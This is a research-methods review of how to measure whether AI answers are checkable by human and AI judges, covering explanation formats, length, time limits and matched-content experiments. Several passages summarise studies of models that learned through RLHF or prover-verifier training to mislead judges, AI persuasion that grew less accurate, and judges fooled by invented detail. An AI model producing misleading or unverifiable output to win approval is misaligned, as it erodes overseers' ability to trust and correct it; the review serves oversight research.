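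Researchers also have to choose the right *Y*. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to measure how much new information an explanation adds. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a model might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. The explanation makes the model's answer easy to predict, but only because it restates it. Two earlier measures gave high scores to such empty explanations, and *RORA* (2024) describes the same weakness in a direct use of V-information. Chen and colleagues' solution is to subtract whatever an empty explanation already provides. If *B* is the question and answer rewritten as a statement and *R* is the explanation, the score is

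H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *R*, *B*).

Here, however, *Y* is the answer that the explanation supports, whether or not it is correct. An explanation of a wrong answer gets a positive score if it offers new reasons for that answer. This is suitable for studying how well explanations support answers, but in a study of checkability *Y* must be the correctness of the answer, because otherwise a format would score well for supporting wrong answers.

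### Counting what a format contains

Researchers usually count words or facts instead of estimating bits. The materials from the experiment in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) show how much the result depends on what they count. The experiment used a system that answered questions from Wikipedia. One question asked how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had, and the system correctly answered two. It could support the answer with one sentence from Wikipedia, a longer passage, or a summary the researchers had written to be about as long as the sentence.

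| Measure | Sentence | Summary | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14 | 17 | 76 |
| Content units | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Content units that bear on the number of seasons | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Content units per 10 words | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

These counts exclude the system's opening words about its confidence and its source. The sentence states that Netflix cancelled the series after two seasons and gives the date of the announcement. The summary omits the date and gives a $200 million loss as the reason for the cancellation. The passage adds who made the decision, an actor's roles in each season and the series' history at another company.

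The passage has more than five times as many words as the sentence and four times as many content units. But much of this content is irrelevant to the question, and two of the three relevant units repeat or weakly confirm the number in the first sentence. The summary has the highest density but no more relevant evidence than the sentence. Someone else might divide the text differently, for instance by counting the actor's two roles as one unit, so a study should publish its counting rules and check that two people who apply them get similar numbers.

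Counting claims can be reliable on a large scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations in which AI models tried to change people's political opinions. Counts by GPT-4o correlated at 0.87 with counts by professional fact-checkers. The researchers call the number of claims "information density", but it is a total for each conversation, not a rate per word.

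A reliable count of claims can still be a poor measure of evidence, because it includes false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasive strategies and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a similar relationship. Constraining the AI reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 on average, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI conditions. Both results are partly correlational, since the conditions changed more than the number of claims. They also concern opinions, which have no correct verdict. But they suggest that a format with more evidence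 items could raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

### More content at the same length

González and colleagues' experiment separates length from content more clearly than any other available study. They divided 525 online workers into seven groups of 75. Five groups heard the system's responses and two read them on a screen. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, and they excluded the first four from the analysis as practice. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer.

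One group heard only the answer. A second also heard the system's confidence, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. The other groups also received the confidence, along with a sentence, a summary or a passage. Responses with the sentence or the summary lasted about 15 seconds on average when spoken, and those with the passage lasted 30 to 40 seconds.

| What the judge received | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Implied acceptance of correct answers |
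|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken, answer only | 57.2% | – | – |
| Spoken, with confidence | 68.1% | 40% | about 76% |
| Spoken, with confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 34% | about 85% |
| Spoken, with confidence and summary | 71.3% | not significantly below 40% | – |
| Spoken, with confidence and passage | 70.4% | not significantly below 40% | – |
| On screen, with confidence and sentence | 74.7% | 32% | about 81% |
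| On screen, with confidence and passage | 77.6% | 30% | about 85% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that exactly half of the answers were wrong.

Listeners scored 5.2 points lower with the passage than with the sentence it contained, a significant difference that González and colleagues had predicted. The passage took at least twice as long to hear, which could explain the difference. But listeners also scored 4.3 points lower with the summary than with the sentence, although the summary was just as short. They did not do significantly better with the summary than with only the system's confidence. Shortening the passage while keeping more of its content than the sentence did therefore brought little or no benefit.

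González and colleagues attribute this to density. They cite the Time-Based Resource Sharing model of working memory, in which mental load depends on both the complexity of the material and the time available to process it. A listener who is still working out one fact has to take in the next and, unlike a reader, cannot glance back. Workers' ratings fit this account, since workers described the summary as long more often than the sentence, although the two took the same time. Among workers whose written comments the researchers classified, 52% of the summary group and 22% of the sentence group wanted shorter responses.

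The evidence for density is only suggestive. Nobody measured memory load, and the comparison between the summary and the sentence was not among the five that González and colleagues registered in advance. The system also introduced the two differently. It presented the sentence as evidence it had found in Wikipedia and the summary as its own condensed version, so listeners may have trusted the sentence more. In the *Marco Polo* example, the summary's extra content was also irrelevant to the question. Denser text might do better if every added fact helped to check the answer.

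On a screen, judges who saw the passage scored 2.9 points higher than those who saw the sentence. This difference is reported only as *p* < 0.4, which is far from significant, so the data do not show that the extra sentences helped readers, although González and colleagues describe the longer explanation as more effective for readers. Judges given the passage scored significantly higher when they read it on a screen than when they heard it, by 7.2 points. The content and the number of words were identical, so the difference must come from how judges received the passage.

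The extra evidence also helped judges recognise correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. Compared with hearing the confidence alone, hearing the sentence raised acceptance of correct answers by about 9 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6. This may be partly because González and colleagues removed cases in which a correct answer came with irrelevant evidence, so the evidence always supported the correct answers. Outside an experiment, some correct answers come with poor evidence, and careful judges may reject them.

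Between 60% and 65% of the judges' mistakes involved evidence that sounded plausible but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and gave a short biography that did not mention adoption. Most of the other mistakes involved evidence that shared words with the question. When asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence about the 30 teams in two leagues. The same sentence refuted the answer by saying that each league has 15 teams, but many judges still accepted it. A count of evidence items would include that sentence as support for the answer.

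### What a second source adds

Some formats combine an explanation with the sources behind it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether the combination is better than either one alone. Each of the 80 participants checked 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, on subjects such as the moons of Neptune and the careers of baseball managers. Half of the claims were false.

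The study had five groups of 16 people. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search algorithm, averaging 188 words each. The third saw the claim with a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw a contrastive explanation, with one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

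| What the judge saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The informative comparisons are those within each column, because the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for people. The group that saw only the claim scored lower on them.

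Overall, judges were right 73% of the time with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation, but the difference was large once claims were split by whether GPT-3.5 was right. Judges who saw the explanation followed its verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. The paragraphs were less helpful on claims GPT-3.5 got right, but much less harmful on claims it got wrong.

Adding the paragraphs to the explanation made no difference to accuracy when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but this gain was not significant, and judges still did worse than with the paragraphs alone. The paragraphs did change how some judges worked. Among judges who correctly rejected a wrong verdict, most of those with both sources cited the paragraphs, while those with only the explanation most often said that it contradicted itself.

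Adding the explanation to the paragraphs is a different case, since GPT-3.5 had written it from those paragraphs. It could contribute a selection of the relevant facts, an inference from them and a verdict, but no new evidence. Accuracy rose by 8 points when the verdict was right and fell by 11 when it was wrong. If the AI's verdict is right for a share *r* of the claims, the overall change is

8*r* − 11(1 − *r*) points.

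The explanation's net effect is positive when *r* is above about 58%. It adds about 4 points at GPT-3.5's 78% and subtracts 1.5 at 50%. A more accurate model would make the combination look better even if judges became no better at catching its mistakes.

Si and colleagues' experiment was too small to establish their conclusion that combining the sources brings no benefit over the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, the 8-point gain from adding paragraphs to the explanation has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a moderate loss. The combination took longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs alone and 1.0 for the explanation alone.

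The contrastive explanation raised judges' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others, because judges no longer had a single verdict to follow. Both changes were significant. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, while the argument against it gave the true one, fifth. A judge who saw only the two arguments had twice as many statements about the ranking but no way to tell which was true. In 42% of the comments the researchers classified, judges based their verdict on which side seemed stronger.

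More text from the same model is therefore a weak substitute for access to its source. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but the CSIRO study found a similar weakness in AI explanations in 2026. Access to the source helps only if it contains what the judge needs. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least some of the necessary evidence, and judges who relied on them were much less accurate on those claims.

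### Detail that only looks like evidence

AI judges can also mistake detail for evidence, even when they have what they need to check it. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They define an informative answer as one that goes well beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one of their cases, the judge is given a photograph of a park bench and two answers to a question about the park's name. One answer correctly says that the name is not visible. The other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge prefers the second answer, even though the same model says that the photograph does not show the name when asked the question directly.

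To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. Human raters agreed with its choice on more than 90% of a sample of pairs. The researchers then compared the judges' accuracy when people had preferred the more informative answer with their accuracy when people had preferred the less informative one.

| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer was more informative | Accuracy when it was less informative | Informativeness bias (points) | Bias after equalising length (points) |
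|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 33.7 |

Accuracy on the second set of pairs fell well below 50%, so the judges were systematically choosing the wrong answer. If the pairs had only been harder, accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. The bias may be partly due to the judges' instructions, which asked for depth and detail as well as accuracy. To equalise length, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information. Most of the bias remained, so a fixed word count would not have removed it.

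The problem was hard to see in the original data, where the better answer was the less informative one in only 32% of pairs and all three judges scored above 65%. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly better than guessing. A judge that always chose the more informative answer without looking at the image would have scored 68% on the original data, higher than GPT-4o's 66.5%. Showing GPT-4o the image improved its accuracy by just one point.

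In that dataset, then, informativeness was a real clue to quality, but only because better answers happened to contain more detail. Bayes' rule makes the condition precise:

odds that the answer is correct, given the detail = prior odds × (probability of the detail if the answer is correct ÷ probability of the detail if it is incorrect).

Suppose that half of a system's answers are correct, and that it attaches a citation to 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones. The ratio of these rates is 3, so an answer with a citation has a 75% chance of being correct. If the system later learns to attach citations to 90% of its incorrect answers as well, the ratio falls to 1, and the judge learns nothing from the presence of a citation. The judge can do better by reading the cited source. If the source supports 85% of the correct answers and only 10% of the incorrect ones, the ratio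 is 8.5, and an answer that passes this check has an 89% chance of being correct.

Added detail is evidence that an answer is correct if correct answers are more likely than incorrect ones to contain such detail, or if their details are more likely to hold up when checked. The first condition is unreliable because language models can produce detailed support for almost any answer. The second depends on what the judge can see and understand. In some debate experiments, for example, judges cannot see the text that the debaters quote from.

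Expert knowledge may not be enough to protect a judge from being misled by extra evidence. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed six radiologists an AI model's assessments of 36 lung nodules, half of which were wrong. Some assessments came with no explanation, some with scores for features such as roundness, and some with both the scores and typical examples of each feature. The radiologists were most accurate with the fullest explanation when the model was right, but least accurate with it when the model was wrong. They also tended to be more confident in the model when given more explanation. With six participants, these are only tendencies. The model produced scores and examples for every nodule, so their presence did not indicate whether its assessment was correct, which may explain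 the results.

Zou and colleagues tried to make their judges check the detail in answers before choosing between them. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, then merges the corrections into a reference text and compares the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs in which the better answer was less informative rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, though it still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Its accuracy on the other pairs also rose, from 85.3% to 90.1%, so the method did not work by biasing the judge against detail in general.

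## How judges' time and effort enter the comparison

Extra evidence helps only if the judge has time to use it. Some researchers set a time limit, so a longer output leaves less time to check each claim. Others let judges take as long as they like, so a gain in accuracy may come from extra effort.

### Reading speed and time limits

Suppose a judge reads 240 words a minute and has 45 seconds for each solution, which is enough to read 180 words. A 120-word solution takes 30 seconds to read and leaves 15 for checking. A 160-word solution takes 40 seconds and leaves 5, so a third more words removes two-thirds of the checking time. The judge cannot finish reading a 300-word solution.

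If the limit is *T* seconds and a solution has *w* words and *n* content units, a judge who reads *v* words a second has

(*T* − *w*/*v*) ÷ *n*

seconds to check each unit. With four content units, that is 3.75 seconds for the 120-word solution and 1.25 for the 160-word one.

Now suppose each wrong solution contains one error, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. The judge catches the error if they reach it and otherwise accepts the solution. They read only 60% of a 300-word solution, so their false acceptance rate is 40%. They read all of a 120-word solution, so the rate is zero, even if the sentences in both are equally clear.

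Real judges can skim, but there is some evidence that having less time makes reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which 28 participants assessed pathology images. Time pressure raised a measure of their reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55.

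Average accuracy may not reveal the effects of time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found no significant effect of time pressure on overall performance. But when wrong AI advice led participants to abandon a correct assessment, their average error was 27.8 under time pressure and 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence, since there were only 38 such cases.

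### A study with a 45-second limit

Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 study shows how hard it is to separate time from other causes. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Human judges then assessed solutions from before this training and from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into it.

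The judges had a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues warned them in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything, and told them to guess from what they had read if time ran out. The judges were paid for completing the task and were not told whether their verdicts were right. Seventy-five judges took part, and the dataset contains 15,983 verdicts, including those on solutions from a second training method.

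Judges could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions produced before the training, but they were slower and less accurate on those produced after it. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The time limit was tight even for ordinary solutions. The paper's sample task has a question of about 57 words and a solution of about 210, counting each number as a word. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take about 67 seconds, so many judges probably skimmed.

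The longer solutions left judges less time for checking, which could explain the result even if the solutions were no less clear. The odd style could also explain it, since a judge may be unable to follow a garbled solution no matter how much time they have. The same training made the solutions both longer and odder, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The incorrect solutions from later versions of the model probably also concerned harder problems. Kirchner and colleagues took up to one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from each version, and as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones. Judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Kirchner and colleagues grouped the results by how often the model solved each problem, but they formed the groups separately for each version, so the hardest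 group may not contain the same problems each time.

The scoring method may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. The paper defines a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but judges were instructed to assess the whole solution. If the researchers scored verdicts by the final answer, they would have counted a judge as mistaken for following the instructions and rejecting garbled reasoning that ended in the right answer.

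Results from the second training method, which rewarded solutions that a small AI judge could check, suggest that length alone does not necessarily hurt judges' performance. Human judges became faster and more accurate during this training, and by the end were about as accurate as on the original model's solutions. In one example OpenAI published, the solution grew from about 25 words to nearly 70 over five rounds. One example does not establish the average length, though, and both versions are short enough to read comfortably in 45 seconds.

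Kirchner and colleagues also report data from an earlier pilot that they call potentially flawed. Ten judges had one minute per solution and saw solutions from earlier training rounds first, over about a month, so practice or fatigue could look like an effect of the model's training. The finding that judges got worse at assessing solutions from a model trained to mislead comes from this pilot. The true decline was larger than the measured one if judges improved with practice, and smaller if they grew tired. This flaw does not affect the 45-second results, which come from a separate study in which the researchers assigned solutions to judges at random.

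*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) handled difficulty better by measuring false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve of. False acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. However, the questions were about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and judges had three minutes for each answer. At 240 words a minute, they could read only about a fifth of a passage in that time. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors.

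A researcher could separate the causes of Kirchner and colleagues' result by rewriting each solution from 7,000 steps in three ways. The first rewrite would fix the language but keep the length, the second would cut the repeated methods but keep the odd style, and the third would make both changes. All three would keep the original errors and final answer, so difficulty would be the same. A rewriting model like Kim and Lee's translator could produce them, but the researcher would have to confirm that it did not correct or reveal any errors.

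Judges would see the four versions both with a 45-second limit and without one. If they were less accurate on the long, clear version than on the short, clear one only under the limit, the likely cause would be lack of time. If the odd style still lowered accuracy without a limit, lack of time could not fully explain the drop.

### When judges decide when to stop

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges choose how long to continue. The judges answered questions about short stories that they could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted short passages from it. In a consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was correct half of the time. After each round, the judge could either give a final verdict or continue at a small cost. A judge who continued *t* times and ended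 with probability *p* on the correct answer scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, so extra rounds cannot explain why debate did better. Judges may have prolonged the consultancies because they were still unsure, in which case the weaker format partly caused the extra rounds.

How much effort debate saved depends on the measure. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, measured in rounds. But each round of debate contained more text, 1,319 characters compared with 1,004. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, which makes debates about 11% shorter. These figures don't measure time, so judges could have spent just as long on a debate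 as on a consultancy.

Some judges may have reached wrong verdicts because they stopped too early. Of about 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 6 had lasted only one round, and in 2 the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. In these cases, the debaters had no chance to answer the argument that had persuaded the judge. The corresponding figures for about 25 mistaken consultancies were 2 and 1. These counts do not prove that stopping early caused the mistakes, because the analysis covers only wrong verdicts, and many correct verdicts may also have come after one round.

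Michael and colleagues calculated that, under the scoring rule, a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. They suggest that judges stopped anyway because another round took time and effort, which the score did not include. An experiment without a time limit therefore measures both how well judges can check and how much effort they are willing to make.

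More time doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They were then right 73% to 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

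### What response time measures

A fast verdict can mean that an output was easy to check or that the judge was careless. *HoT* (2025) tested the effect of highlighting key facts in AI answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions. The wording was the same with and without highlights. The 63 student judges had up to two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
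| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| False acceptance rate | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights made judges about a quarter faster, but also much more likely to accept a wrong answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy would be 69.7% with highlights and 75.5% without. A researcher who measured only time would have concluded that highlights made the answers easier to check.

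*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a small user study in which eighteen student volunteers used a graph that merged twelve AI solutions, the twelve raw solutions, or a transcript of AI models debating. They had to find the central point of the reasoning and the step where the solutions diverged. They were 82% accurate with the graph (median time 3.4 minutes), 82% with the raw solutions (5.1 minutes) and 79% with the transcript (4.4 minutes). The graph was probably easier to use, since the volunteers were fastest with it and rated it as the least effort. But 36 evaluations per format were too few to reliably detect a moderate difference in accuracy, and the volunteers did not have to accept or reject an answer. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats improved both speed and accuracy.

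Slow verdicts are just as hard to interpret. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster. This is only a correlation, but careful people may well take longer. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges took longer on the solutions they judged less accurately, probably because those solutions were harder to follow.

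Judges may also check less because they trust the AI more. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. A format that makes an AI system look reliable could have a similar effect, as may have happened with the highlights.

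Lijo also models checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it in *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Let *q* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *c* the cost in minutes of missing one, and *R* the time needed to fix one. A judge who wants to minimise the total expected time should check for

*V* = κ ln[*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ]

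minutes, or not at all if the result is negative.

Even an ideal judge may spend longer on a format that is easier to check. With Lijo's example values of 600 minutes for *c* and 10 for *R*, consider a new format that halves κ from 5 minutes to 2.5. If 10% of the outputs contain an error, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. If only 1% do, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking was barely worthwhile with the old format. Fewer errors escape in both cases.

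### Excluding judges or adjusting for time

Researchers often exclude very fast judges because they may not have read the material. Excluding them can bias a comparison if the format changes how long judges take. In the following invented example, two formats are equally checkable.

| Judges | Share of each group | Time with short format | Time with long format | Accuracy with either format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
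| Careful | 80% | 50 s | 100 s | 80% |
| Careless | 20% | 20 s | 40 s | 50% |

Average accuracy is 74% in both groups. Excluding everyone who took less than 30 seconds removes all the careless judges from the short-format group but none from the long-format group. Accuracy then rises to 80% for the short format and stays at 74% for the long one.

Adjusting statistically for response time can make the comparison worse. Suppose the researcher compares only judges who took between 40 and 50 seconds. With the short format, these are the careful judges, who are 80% accurate. With the long format, they are the careless ones, who are 50% accurate. The formats appear to differ by 30 percentage points at equal time. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but selecting judges by response time, which the format affects, makes them different.

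In an earlier study with 192 participants, Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. One group had two extra AI arguments to read, so a hasty participant in that group was more likely to exceed two minutes and stay in the study. This would make the extra arguments look less useful than they were. The bias may be small, since participants took about seven minutes per question.

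Kirchner and colleagues excluded four judges whose accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. Each judge had seen solutions from every version of the model, so the exclusion removed the same people from every condition. If each judge had seen only one format, excluding judges this way would probably have removed more of them from the harder format and made that format look easier to check than it was.

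It is safer to exclude judges based on what they do before they see the format, such as a comprehension test or practice questions that are the same for everyone. Researchers can also report the results with nobody excluded.

### Ways to handle time

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same time limit for every format | Accuracy at a fixed cost in time | The result may depend on the limit |
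| No limit, with time reported | The accuracy and time that judges choose | Both depend on motivation |
| Time in proportion to length | Accuracy with equal time per word | Padding earns extra time |
| Payment for correct verdicts | Accuracy of judges with a reason to try | Time can still differ between formats |
| Several limits, assigned at random | How accuracy changes with time | It needs many more verdicts |

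Lijo's search formula shows why the choice of time limit matters. Suppose judges need an average of 20 seconds to find an error in one format and 40 seconds in another. With a 45-second limit, they find 89.5% of the errors in the first and 67.5% in the second. With a three-minute limit, they find nearly all the errors in both, and the gap shrinks to about 1 point. With no limit, they might spend 45 seconds on the first format and 90 on the second, and find 89.5% of the errors in each. Someone who measured only accuracy could therefore report a gap of 22 points, a gap of 1 point or no gap for the same two formats.

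Giving judges time in proportion to length removes the disadvantage of longer outputs. If judges get 45 seconds for a 120-word solution, they get 112.5 seconds for a 300-word one, which leaves 37.5 seconds for checking after the 75 seconds it takes to read. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether the claims are equally clear, but it is less useful to a developer, who has to pay for the extra time.

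Payment may encourage judges to check more carefully, but there is little evidence that it does. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, but did not test whether this helped. In Recchia and colleagues' earlier study, telling participants about a £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. This was a weak test because the bonus depended on whether an AI model did better when it imitated their questioning, not on their own verdicts. In their later study, the second wave of freelancers earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The group without additional AI guidance was 74% accurate in both waves, but the researchers did not assign people to waves at random.

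Assigning several time limits at random gives the most information. A researcher might give judges 30, 60, 120 or 240 seconds with each format, then plot the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers separately against time. The two rates should be kept separate because real judges may not follow the search formula, which assumes that more checking can only help. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong answers as they did more research. Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second limit gives only one point on each curve, which is not enough to tell whether judges would have done as well on the later solutions with more time.

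## Showing the same content in different formats

Two formats are not comparable if one contains more to check, even when judges get equal time for each. A matched-content design removes that difference, but the main difficulty is ensuring that the content is the same.

### Building matched versions

The safest approach is to list the content units first and write every version from that list. A researcher who converts prose into a table may add facts to fill the cells, or drop a remark that has no obvious place in a row.

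Suppose a school orders 12 boxes of 8 pencils and 15 boxes of 6 pens, then gives away 40 items. How many are left? A correct solution has four content units:

1. The school has 12 × 8 = 96 pencils.
2. It has 15 × 6 = 90 pens.
3. That makes 96 + 90 = 186 items.
4. After it gives away 40, 186 − 40 = 146 are left.

The researcher also needs a wrong version, and should put the error into the list before writing it up in either structure. Changing the second result to 80 makes the total 176 and the answer 136. The last two units follow correctly from the wrong figure, so the solution contains a single error. Here is the wrong list as prose:

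> The school has 12 × 8 = 96 pencils. It has 15 × 6 = 80 pens. That makes 96 + 80 = 176 items in total. After it gives away 40, 176 − 40 = 136 are left.

And here it is as a table:

| Item | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 12 × 8 | 96 |
| Pens | 15 × 6 | 80 |
| Total | 96 + 80 | 176 |
| Left after giving away 40 | 176 − 40 | 136 |

The prose has 31 words and the table has 23, counting each number as a word. The effect of format at fixed content includes any effect of this difference in length.

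Small decisions can make the formats differ in content. Leaving out the table's middle column would remove all four calculations. Adding a row for the number of boxes would introduce an unnecessary fact, and shading the row for the pens would draw attention to the error.

To check that the versions have the same content, the researcher can give each one to readers who have not seen the original list of claims and ask them to write down every claim they find. Comparing their lists with the original shows what each version has lost or gained. The readers should have plenty of time, because if they are rushed, they will list fewer claims from the format that is harder to read, and the researcher could mistake a difference in ease of reading for a difference in content.

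In a large study, the researcher can audit a random sample of pairs. If readers find no discrepancies in 100 pairs, the true rate of mismatched pairs is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Mismatches in 3% of pairs could explain at most 3 percentage points of a difference in accuracy, even if every judge got one version right and the other wrong. An audit of that size can therefore rule out mismatches as the full explanation for a 12-point difference, but not for a 2-point one.

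The last step is to decide who sees what. Each problem should appear in every structure, with and without the error, but no judge should see the same problem twice. With two structures, this takes four groups of judges:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Prose, correct | Prose, wrong | Table, correct | Table, wrong |
| Group 2 | Prose, wrong | Table, correct | Table, wrong | Prose, correct |
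| Group 3 | Table, correct | Table, wrong | Prose, correct | Prose, wrong |
| Group 4 | Table, wrong | Prose, correct | Prose, wrong | Table, correct |

When the same judges check the same problems in two formats, hard problems and careless judges affect both formats equally. But judges who switch between formats may carry habits from one to the other. Giving each judge only one format avoids this but takes more judges, and every group should still see the same problems.

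### An experiment with four formats

Zhou and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They took solutions to school mathematics problems from an existing dataset with labelled errors, choosing 50 correct solutions and 50 with each of nine types of error, such as a wrong calculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each solution into a tagged list of facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables, with a tag on any wrong step. Another language model combined each list with a fixed template for each format, producing 2,000 web pages.

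The plain text version gave the steps as paragraphs. The interactive text version showed one step at a time. A third version turned each step into a line of pseudo-code, which resembles a computer program but is meant for people to read. The fourth was a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as the lines between them.

The results come from 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each used one format and judged ten solutions, one correct and nine wrong, with no time limit. They named the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

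| Format | Accuracy | Accuracy in locating the error | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students using each interactive format were significantly more accurate than those using plain text, and significantly better at locating errors. The evidence for the difference in accuracy was strongest for the graph (*p* = 0.003), while the difference was barely significant for interactive text (*p* = 0.047). No two formats differed significantly in time, so the apparent gain in speed is uncertain.

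Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the graph group. The interactive formats might therefore have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Whatever share of the correct solutions students accepted, the accuracy figures imply that they accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong ones with plain text and between 5% and 16% with the graph. So students using the graph did accept fewer wrong solutions. But each format had only about 31 verdicts on correct solutions, too few to establish whether those students also rejected more of the correct ones.

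The location results are better evidence that students were checking the solutions. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so a student who rejected one on a hunch and then guessed would name the right step only 14% to 25% of the time. Suspicion alone is therefore unlikely to have raised accuracy in locating errors from 66% to 85%. However, part of the gain may have come from the interactive versions making it easier to say which step was which.

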